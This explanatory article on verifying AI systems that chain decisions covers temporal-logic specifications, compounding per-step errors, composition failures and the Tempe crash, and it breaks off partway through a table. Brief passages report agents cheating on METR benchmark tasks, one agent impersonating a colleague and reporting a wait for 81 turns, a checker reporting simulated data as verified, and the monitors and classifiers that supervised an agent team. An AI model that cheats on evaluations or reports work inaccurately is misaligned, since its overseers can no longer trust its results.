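# Verifying sequential decisions and emergent behaviour in systems that combine several AI methods

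## What does it mean to verify a system made of several AI methods?

Verifying a system means checking it against a precise statement of how it must behave. Engineers have done this for decades with computer chips and aircraft software. It is harder to do for systems that combine several AI methods, such as a language model that calls tools, or a neural network that estimates distances from camera images and passes them to a brake controller. Such a system makes many decisions in a row, and each decision changes the situation for the next. It can fail because of the order of its decisions or what one part passes to another, even when every decision and every part looks fine on its own.

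Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) define a compound AI system as one that handles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or an outside tool. A component is any part with its own inputs and outputs, whether a large neural network or twenty lines of ordinary code.

### Kinds of combination

In the simplest case, a vision network feeds a controller. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network receives a picture of the taxiway and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line, in metres, and its angle to that line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. This creates a feedback loop, because steering moves the plane and so changes the next picture. An early error in the estimates therefore affects what the network receives later.

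A language model with tools and a memory also works in a loop, but its loop runs through text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits such a system into the model, a tool runner and a runtime. The model receives text and writes text. The runtime looks for a tool call in what the model wrote and passes it to the tool runner, which executes it and may change a database. The runtime then adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes again. The software around the model, which supplies its instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions, is usually called the harness. The model and harness together make an agent, which is anything that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts. Microsoft sells an agent for bookkeeping which, according to the company's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, monitors a mailbox for invoices, identifies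 each one's supplier, suggests accounts with the help of past transactions, and drafts the entry.

Other systems pair a learned model with a search program. In AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, a language model repeatedly suggests constructions and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them. AlphaCode 2, another example from Zaharia and colleagues, uses language models to write up to a million candidate solutions to one programming problem and then filters them. This division of labour matters for verification because, if AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine is sound, a bad suggestion from the model wastes time but cannot lead the system to prove a false statement.

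A system can also be a team of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one at the AI company Anthropic, with a lead and 999 helpers. In 28.7 hours, the team wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can check step by step. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, and all of them shared a code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. Beyond the two roles, nobody told them how to organise themselves, which can be hard for agents. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a clear input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

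A programmer can fix the order of a system's steps in code or let a model choose it while the system runs. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of system a pipeline and the second a network. In a pipeline, an early mistake can pass unnoticed into every later stage, but the order of the steps can be read from the code. In a network, the same bug report can trigger different tool calls on different runs, so the order has to be checked too.

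### An invoice agent and an emergency brake

Two small systems are enough to explain the vocabulary. One is an invented invoice agent. It is a language model with tools for reading an invoice, looking up the matching order, asking a manager for approval, and paying. Its only rule is never to pay without prior approval. Microsoft's Payables Agent, by comparison, only makes drafts, and a person has to approve them before anything goes into the books. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* lists order matching and approval flows among the features the product does not support. Unlike Microsoft's agent, the invented one can make payments itself, so whether it follows its rule depends on when it pays.

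The other is a car's emergency brake, which *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses to demonstrate a verification tool of the same name. Three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if that car is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which relies on a neural network, probably works well but has no guarantee. A short piece of code passes the median of the three measurements to a brake controller, which brakes fully when the distance is below a danger threshold that depends on the car's speed.

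Suppose that in heavy rain the radar measures 31 metres, the camera 30 and the laser 9. The median is 30, so the laser's error does no harm. One wrong sensor can never push the median outside the range of the other two, but two wrong sensors can make the median wrong.

### States, actions and runs

The *state* is everything about a system and its surroundings at one moment that affects what happens next. For the brake, that means the distance, the speeds of both cars and the weather. For the invoice agent, it means the text in the model's input, the contents of its memory, the order database, and whether the manager has approved. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, such as calling the payment tool or applying the brake. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Engineers can write that rule themselves, as with the brake's threshold, or get it by training,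 as with a language model. Often the policy must rely on an observation instead of the true state. The brake controller, for example, receives an estimate of the distance, which may differ from the true distance. A *run*, also called a trajectory or trace, is one complete sequence of states, actions and observations.

A *Markov decision process* puts numbers on all this. It lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. For the invoice agent, one entry might be that in the state "order found, no approval yet" the action "ask the manager" leads to "approved" with probability 0.9 and to "refused" with probability 0.1. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), then the probability of a whole run from a given starting state is a product over its steps:

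π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Suppose that after finding the order, the agent asks the manager for approval 99 times out of 100 and pays immediately the other time. Then it asks and gets approval with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and it breaks its rule with probability 0.01.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so whoever builds the model must include in the state any history that matters. If the state omits whether approval has arrived, a proper payment and an improper one lead to the same state, and no analysis can distinguish them. For a language model with a long memory, the states get very large, and the number of possible runs soon exceeds what people could test.

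Such a model can include all the inner workings of some components, such as the median, whose code anybody can read. A *black box* is a component that a checker can run but whose inner workings the checker does not use. The camera network is a typical example. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that treat a whole system this way. Whether something is a black box depends partly on the checker. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calculates bounds through the layers of a neural network that brakes on the basis of images, so it does not treat the network as a black box. Users of a commercial language model have less choice because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, its provider does not even disclose the probabilities of all the words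 that the model might write next.

### The invoice rule as a formula

A *specification* is a precise statement of which runs are acceptable. It has to cover the whole run because a breach may not show in the outcome. The supplier, for example, has the same money whether or not the agent asked first. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) cites another team's analysis of customer-service runs by Anthropic's model Claude, in which 83% of the runs that earned full marks for their outcome broke a rule of procedure.

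Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events in a run. In it, the invoice rule is

(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

Here *pay* is true at a step where the agent pays the invoice, and *approve* is true at a step where the manager's approval of that invoice arrives. The sign ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or", and G means "always". The formula can be read as "not pay until approve, or always not pay", which means that the agent does not pay the invoice before approval arrives, and never pays it if approval never arrives.

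The rule needs the part after "or" because, in temporal logic, an "until" statement is true only if the awaited event eventually happens. With the left half alone, a run in which the manager refuses and the agent rightly pays nothing would count as a violation. Xiao and colleagues have a refund rule of this stricter kind, under which an approval must occur. Someone has to decide which of the two rules the company means, since that can't be determined from the logic.

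The invoice rule is a *safety property*, which means it specifies that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite run. Once the agent has read an invoice, looked up the order and paid in breach of the rule, no later step can undo the violation. The brake's rule, that the car never comes closer than a set distance to the car ahead, is also a safety property. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because the payment may still come after any wait, unless somebody declares the run over.

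### Testing, verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In the textbook account, Pezzè and Young's *Software Testing and Analysis* (2008), verification compares one description of a system with the next, such as a detailed design with the overall design, or a program with its specification. Validation compares the specification or the finished product with what people need. Testing, which means running the system on chosen cases and looking at the results, can serve either purpose.

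The invoice agent can easily follow its rule without meeting the company's need. Suppose its maker proves that it never pays without approval. A manager who gets two hundred requests a day starts to approve them unread, and a forged invoice goes through. The proof was correct, but the company needed protection against fraud, and the rule only required approval.

Researchers use "verification" and "validation" loosely. Vin and colleagues count a series of simulated drives as a "verification procedure", while Mirto and colleagues class almost everything as validation, including monitoring during operation. For mixed systems, it makes sense to use "verification" for any check against a stated specification, since hardly anyone can prove everything about a system that includes a camera network or a language model.

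### What a check can return

The strongest result is a proof that every run of a model meets the specification. For example, Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that a component inside the brake's control system commands full braking whenever the estimated distance is too small. The proof concerns only the code between the estimate and the command, so it holds in any weather and any traffic but does not show that the estimate is right.

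Where a proof is out of reach, a check can still yield a probability with a confidence. In the brake example, regulators want evidence that the car keeps its distance in at least y% of cases, with confidence z. The probability is the share of all drives that go well, while the confidence describes how reliable the checking method is. If engineers repeated their whole series of tests many times, they would calculate a somewhat different lower bound each time, and the confidence is the share of repetitions in which the bound would be correct. If p is the true probability that a run meets the specification and V is the bound that the method produces, the method has confidence c when P[V ≤ p] ≥ c. Vin and colleagues assume such a result for the car's actual braking power, namely that full braking slows the car by the required amount with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, and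 reason that outside tests could establish it.

A check may also find a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the specification, such as "read the invoice, look up the order, pay". A single counterexample refutes the claim that all runs are acceptable and gives engineers a specific failure to fix, but failing to find one proves much less.

Akinwande and colleagues look for counterexamples first because that step takes the least computation. They divide the possible starting states into cells, simulate many drives from each, and mark a cell as falsified if any drive is unsafe. Then they try to prove the other cells safe. If neither attempt succeeds, the cell stays "unresolved", meaning the method could not determine whether the car is safe when it starts there.

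### The model and the specification behind a guarantee

A checker works with a model of the system and its surroundings, usually an *abstraction*, a smaller model that stands in for the real thing. Its result is therefore about that model. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that their model of the sensor and the scene is faithful. Counterexamples need the same caution, since a run that is possible in the abstraction may be impossible in the real system.

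In the brake study, Vin and colleagues note that their test results are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their case study contains no camera network, only a simulated camera that reports the true distance plus a small random error. A real network might misjudge one type of lorry every time, and the study provides no evidence about such errors. Most of the field also works in simulation. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on checking agents and recorded a simulated environment in 175 and a real one in 54.

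A guarantee also covers only what its specification states. The invoice formula, for example, permits the agent to pay an approved invoice twice. In the Fermat project, Lean checked the proof, so people can accept the theorem without trusting any of the thousand agents, but Lean did not check how the agents behaved while they worked. Martin reports that Anthropic guarded against bad behaviour by cutting the virtual machines off from the internet, having a classifier examine every shell command and file edit before it ran, and having a monitor review the agents' actions. These precautions are sensible and provide some evidence that the agents behaved well, but they do not prove it.

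Finally, a guarantee applies to only one version of a system. Vin and colleagues warn that retraining a learned component can invalidate all earlier analysis. This is one reason they give each component its own contract, a statement of what it assumes and what it guarantees in return, so that engineers need to recheck only the parts that changed. The invoice agent has the same problem whenever its provider replaces the language model, even if nobody at the company has changed the harness.

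## Why do errors grow when decisions are chained?

The invoice agent asks for approval 99 times out of 100 and otherwise pays immediately. If it treats every invoice independently, the chance that it has asked every time through n invoices is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is still about 90% after ten invoices, but by the 69th the agent has more likely than not paid at least once without asking. The same arithmetic applies to the steps inside one long task. Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation predicts, so a verifier has to know its assumptions.

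### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. Then it gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the number of steps at which success has fallen to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms, which gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the horizon length. The table gives the first step at which success falls below 50%, 80% and 99%.

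| Accuracy per step | Below 50% | Below 80% | Below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 23 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 224 | 11 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 2,232 | 101 |

Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above it and a horizon roughly ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that small gains in accuracy per step can bring large gains in task length. For example, going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, though the gain looks trivial on a test of short questions. The horizon is much shorter for users who need high reliability. Under the formula, the horizon for 99% success is about one sixty-ninth of the horizon for 50% success, whatever the value of p, and headline figures are usually for 50%.

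The same formula has also been used to argue for pessimism. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both readings assume that accuracy stays constant and that errors are never repaired.

### Hazard and recovery

Dropping the first assumption takes only a small change. The hazard hᵢ is the probability that step i goes wrong, given that every earlier step went right. The chance of n steps without an error is then

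(1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − hₙ)

This holds for any agent, since it only multiplies conditional probabilities. If the hazard is 1 − p at every step, the product is pⁿ. If the hazard starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points at every step, perhaps because the agent has more text to keep track of, the chance of success over 69 steps is about 15%, compared with 50% if the hazard stayed at 1%.

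The hazard can also fall as a task goes on. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average first-step accuracy is 99%, as before, but it completes 62% of 69-step tasks. The errors occur only in the hard tasks, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs that are still error-free. Dependence between errors can therefore raise the completion rate.

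Recovery changes the picture more. Let e be the chance that an agent goes off track at a given step, and r the chance that it gets back on track at a step after that. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after n steps is

r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) · (1 − r − e)ⁿ

When r = 0, this reduces to the simple model. When e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the second term soon becomes negligible and the probability settles at about 95%, so it is about the same after 69 steps as after a thousand.

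Whether recovering from an error is enough depends on the specification. If the invoice agent misreads a supplier's name, it can reread the name before acting on it. But its approval rule is a safety property, so recovery helps only if it happens before the payment. A checker that rejects every wrong step before the next one starts, as Lean did with the Fermat proof, would stop errors from accumulating, but few tasks have such a checker.

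### Policies that leave their training data

A policy's mistakes can also raise its hazard. The classic result comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In the example of the taxiing aircraft, a good pilot stays near the centre line, so the recordings contain few camera images from anywhere else. When the learned policy makes a small mistake, the plane drifts and the camera captures images of a kind that was rare in training. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the plane further from the centre line.

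Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived a limit on this growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert it imitates in a share ε of the states the expert visits, a run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The policy might first depart from the expert at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. After that, it may reach states where its performance was never measured, so it might incur the maximum cost on every remaining step, of which there are up to T.

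With an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step and a run of T = 100 steps, a policy would lose 0.1 steps on average if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened. If the first mistake spoils the rest of the run, the policy loses about 5 steps on average. Over 200 steps it loses about 19, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the loss.

This is a worst case, and a policy that steers back to the centre line after a mistake will do far better. But the theorem shows that a low error rate on the expert's states alone does not guarantee anything better.

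The remedy is to train the policy on the states it reaches itself. In DAgger, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the policy acts, an expert labels the states it reached with the right action, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples together. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, in proportion to the length of the run, T. The method requires an available expert and a policy capable of learning the expert's answers. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

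### Past errors in a language model's text

Language models face a similar mismatch. They first learn to continue text that people wrote, but when used as agents they continue text that contains their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect on a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum.

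All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it might explain this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy dropped somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, so length does some harm. It dropped further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever sum it had, so inherited wrong totals do not explain the further drop. Sinha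 and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long error-free history almost perfectly, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, largely avoided the problem. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because reinforcement learning rewarded them for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text in front of them. They may also work out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history helped the non-thinking models too, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

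Self-conditioning cannot cause the first error in a run, because there is no earlier error to copy. It therefore does not change the chance of a flawless run. It does harm in tasks where the agent could still recover from an error, because it lowers r once an error has occurred.

In another test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 additions. These were the leading models of 2025, and others have since overtaken them.

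### How long a task can agents finish now?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each agent attempt every task six times. It fits a curve of the agent's success against human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a two-hour task, and the horizon does not measure how many steps the agent takes.

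Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor ten weeks earlier. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Agents have since begun to cheat on the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from June: about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 if they are excluded, and more than 270 if they count as successes. METR considers none of these results robust.

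METR published its newest evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

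The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Work inside companies also looks harder than the benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, though the extrapolation may account for some of that gap.

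None of these figures can be converted into an accuracy per step. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were independent slips, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. Instead, GPT-5 seems to find some tasks easy and others hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, which a constant error rate per minute would not produce. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

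### Does success fall geometrically?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), the largest direct test, had mixed results. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. With a standard harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes to 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour and 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours, but was 52.1% on longer tasks.

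Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer, but eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than a geometric decline predicts. They treat a long task as four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so its predicted success rate on long ones was 0.758⁴ = 33%, and its actual rate was 22%. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model reached 63%, against a predicted 30%. Average success also rose slightly from long tasks to very long ones, which no statistical model with a positive failure rate per unit of length can explain.

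The time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how many steps a model must chain together. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The models' scores, which include partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

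In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) instead counted dependent steps, using synthetic tasks and nine older models. A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and in most of the others performance dropped abruptly. Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but a constant hazard could produce the same decline if agents seldom recover, because a growing share of the runs would already have gone wrong.

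Mittal also found that success fell faster when the harness kept only a short window of the history, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting history helped. The effect probably depends on what the harness deletes, because old errors do harm but an agent may need its old results.

Longer tasks also bring different kinds of error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the minimum number of actions grew, planning and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint from the original instructions, came to dominate. A test on short tasks would hardly have revealed these failures, so multiplying its result would not have predicted them.

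### Where failed runs go wrong

In one recorded run, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting was sensible at each turn, given what the agent believed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to explain a method for tracing a failure back to its origin, and applies the method to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems.

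A language model, Claude, annotated the runs by reading each one in full and filling in a form of 38 fields. The study has no figures on how closely people would agree with its annotations. The only outside check uses 88 runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. The step Claude marked as the origin of the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, and later than it in only 11 runs. Some difference is expected, because the earliest mistake need not be the decisive one.

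In those 88 runs, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. If errors were rare and equally likely at every step, the median would be near the middle. Wrong plans and invented facts at the start probably account for part of the difference. Another part may be an artefact, because an agent that repeats steps without progress after its mistake lengthens the run, which makes the mistake look earlier.

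In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief or bad plan. Typically, the agent chose a new action but kept the belief that had made the old one fail.

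The recovery model's r was close to zero in these runs, but it may be higher for agents in general. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, which excluded every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed. They also did not choose the runs at random. Still, the study gives good reason to think that agents often fail when they already have the information they need.

In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the lead agent, and in 25 of those runs the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. No measure of the model's accuracy would include this type of failure. Wang and colleagues found it by searching the raw text, so the finding does not depend on Claude's judgement.

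### What a verifier can do with accuracy per step

Suppose a verifier knows that an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, but not how the errors depend on one another. The chance of at least one error in 69 steps cannot exceed the sum of the 69 separate chances, which is 69%. It also cannot be less than 1%, which it would equal if the same 1% of runs had an error at every step. The share of flawless runs therefore lies between 31% and 99%, and the simple model's figure of 50% is a guess within that range.

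The range narrows as errors become rarer. At one error in 100,000 steps, at least 99.93% of 69-step runs are flawless, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. Very high accuracy per step can therefore support a strong claim about whole runs, if that accuracy can be established, which takes very many tests.

The verifier has to measure accuracy at every stage of the agent's own runs. The running-sum experiment shows that testing on isolated questions is not enough, and testing on an expert's recordings is not enough either. The verifier must also count only the errors that break the rule being checked. An invoice agent that misspells a supplier's name on 1% of its steps has the same accuracy as one that pays without approval on 1% of its steps, but only the second breaks the rule that payments need approval.

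There is also no safe way to extend a result to longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node after another. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, and 87% of the time with eight. With sixteen links it succeeded 13% of the time, far below the 76% that the eight-link result would predict if the success rate per link were constant.

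## How can parts that pass their own tests make an unsafe whole?

In the early 1990s, telephone companies were adding features to their networks faster than engineers could work out how the features would affect one another. Call forwarding sends a call to another number when the line is busy. Call waiting plays a tone to alert the person on the phone to another call. Each works well alone. But if a subscriber has both and a second call comes in on a busy line, both features are supposed to handle it, and neither specification defines which one does. Engineers call this the feature interaction problem. It is a kind of composition failure, a violation that occurs only when parts work together.

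In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that machine learning makes this old problem worse because learned components have no specification in the usual sense. In tax software, engineers can check whether each part produces the right figure from its inputs, and fixing a faulty part should never make the result less correct. A system that writes photo captions has no such test, because people disagree about what a good caption is and its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time.

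Kästner and colleagues take their main example from a 2017 study by Besmira Nushi and others of a system that writes captions for pictures. A vision network lists the objects in a picture, a language model writes 500 sentences with those words, and a third model picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For one photograph, the system wrote that a teddy bear was sitting on a computer, though the picture contained no computer. When the researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse. It described a person with glasses holding the bear, though the picture contained no person. The language model probably rated glasses as more plausible on a person than on a bear. A test of the vision network alone would have shown only that the list of objects had improved.

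### Permissions that are harmless apart

Suppose the invoice agent can pay any invoice that the order database lists as approved. Later, a developer gives it a tool for correcting mistakes in that database. With only the payment tool, the agent can pay only what the manager has approved, and with only the correction tool, it cannot move money at all. With both, it can mark an unapproved invoice as approved and then pay it.

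*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that updates itself. One update to the agent's instructions adds a user, Bob, to a group of authorised people. Another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. An existing rule lets the group use the account. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

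Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the pattern to its smallest form. Let cl(A) be everything that becomes possible, directly or indirectly, for an agent with the set of permissions A. Let u and v be two harmless permissions and f a forbidden act, and suppose the only rule is that u and v together make f possible. Then

cl({u}) = {u}, cl({v}) = {v}, cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}

Two agents can each pass a safety check that an agent with both sets of permissions fails. Checking what each permission leads to on its own will never reveal the problem. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. If all the rules are written down, a program can quickly find a forbidden act by adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. For a real agent, the hard part is getting a complete list of rules.

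In 42.6% of about 900 recorded runs that used several tools, Spera found at least one step that needed more than one earlier result. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like planning an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they are dangerous.

### Outputs that break an unstated assumption

Kästner and colleagues describe two plug-ins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a weather forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiling face. Each passes its own tests. But if the smiley plug-in runs first, it turns the end of the weather code into a face, and the weather plug-in can no longer find the code. Each plug-in relies on the unwritten assumption that it receives the text as the blogger typed it.

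Running the weather plug-in first would solve this conflict, but n plug-ins can form 2ⁿ sets, and their developers mostly do not know about one another. Writing a better specification in advance is also difficult. A plug-in that requires the original text cannot work with any other plug-in that changes it, while one that must accept any text can guarantee very little about the result.

### Errors that supposedly independent parts share

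The emergency brake uses the median of three distance measurements so that one wrong sensor cannot mislead it. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong at once with probability

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose that heavy snow misleads the laser and the camera together 0.5% of the time. Each sensor can still have an error rate of 1%, so separate tests of the sensors would give the same results as before. But at least two sensors are now wrong at least 50 times in 10,000, about 17 times as often.

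Neither the radar maker's guarantee nor the laser maker's covers a narrow motorcycle in the rain, so in that case the brake depends on the camera. Similarly, a second copy of a language model is a weak check on the first because it may well misread an invoice in the same way.

### Feedback between parts

Parts can also affect each other through their surroundings, without exchanging any data. Kästner and colleagues imagine a house with separate controllers for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows. Suppose the heating keeps the room at 22 degrees and the window controller opens the windows above 21. The heater warms the room, the windows open, cold air comes in, and the heater works harder. Each controller does what its maker intended, and testing either one alone would not reveal the conflict. To predict the temperature, an engineer would need to know the house's layout and airflow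 as well as how the controllers work.

An invoice agent can have a loop of this kind in its records. If it chooses accounts from past transactions and an accountant accepts one wrong choice, that choice becomes a precedent. The agent is then more likely to repeat it, and each repetition adds another precedent. Testing the agent on a fixed set of correct records would miss this.

### Context lost in messages

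A single agent can keep the whole history of a task in its input. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages. Suppose one agent reads the company's mail and another makes payments. The first reads that a supplier's invoice is in dispute, but its message to the second contains only the invoice number, the amount and the approval. The second agent would refuse to pay a disputed invoice, but it has no way to know that this one is disputed.

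Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, measured a related effect on 300 computer tasks. In each task, the user's request was harmless but carrying it out could do harm, for example by sending an outsider a document that contained passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working alone, did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. When GPT-5 split up each task and Claude carried out the pieces, the figure rose to 92.7%. It was still about 91% when Claude did both jobs, so the choice of planner explains little of the rise.

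Ding and colleagues attribute the rise to splitting tasks into pieces, since no single piece need look harmful. In a further test, Claude could not work out the user's original intent even from all the pieces together. But the teams were also allowed up to 25 steps per task, compared with 15 for Claude alone, so some of the rise may come from teams getting further with their tasks, including the harmful parts.

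### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and tracked her until the car hit her.

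The system classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object. The usual goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using that object's earlier positions.

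| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
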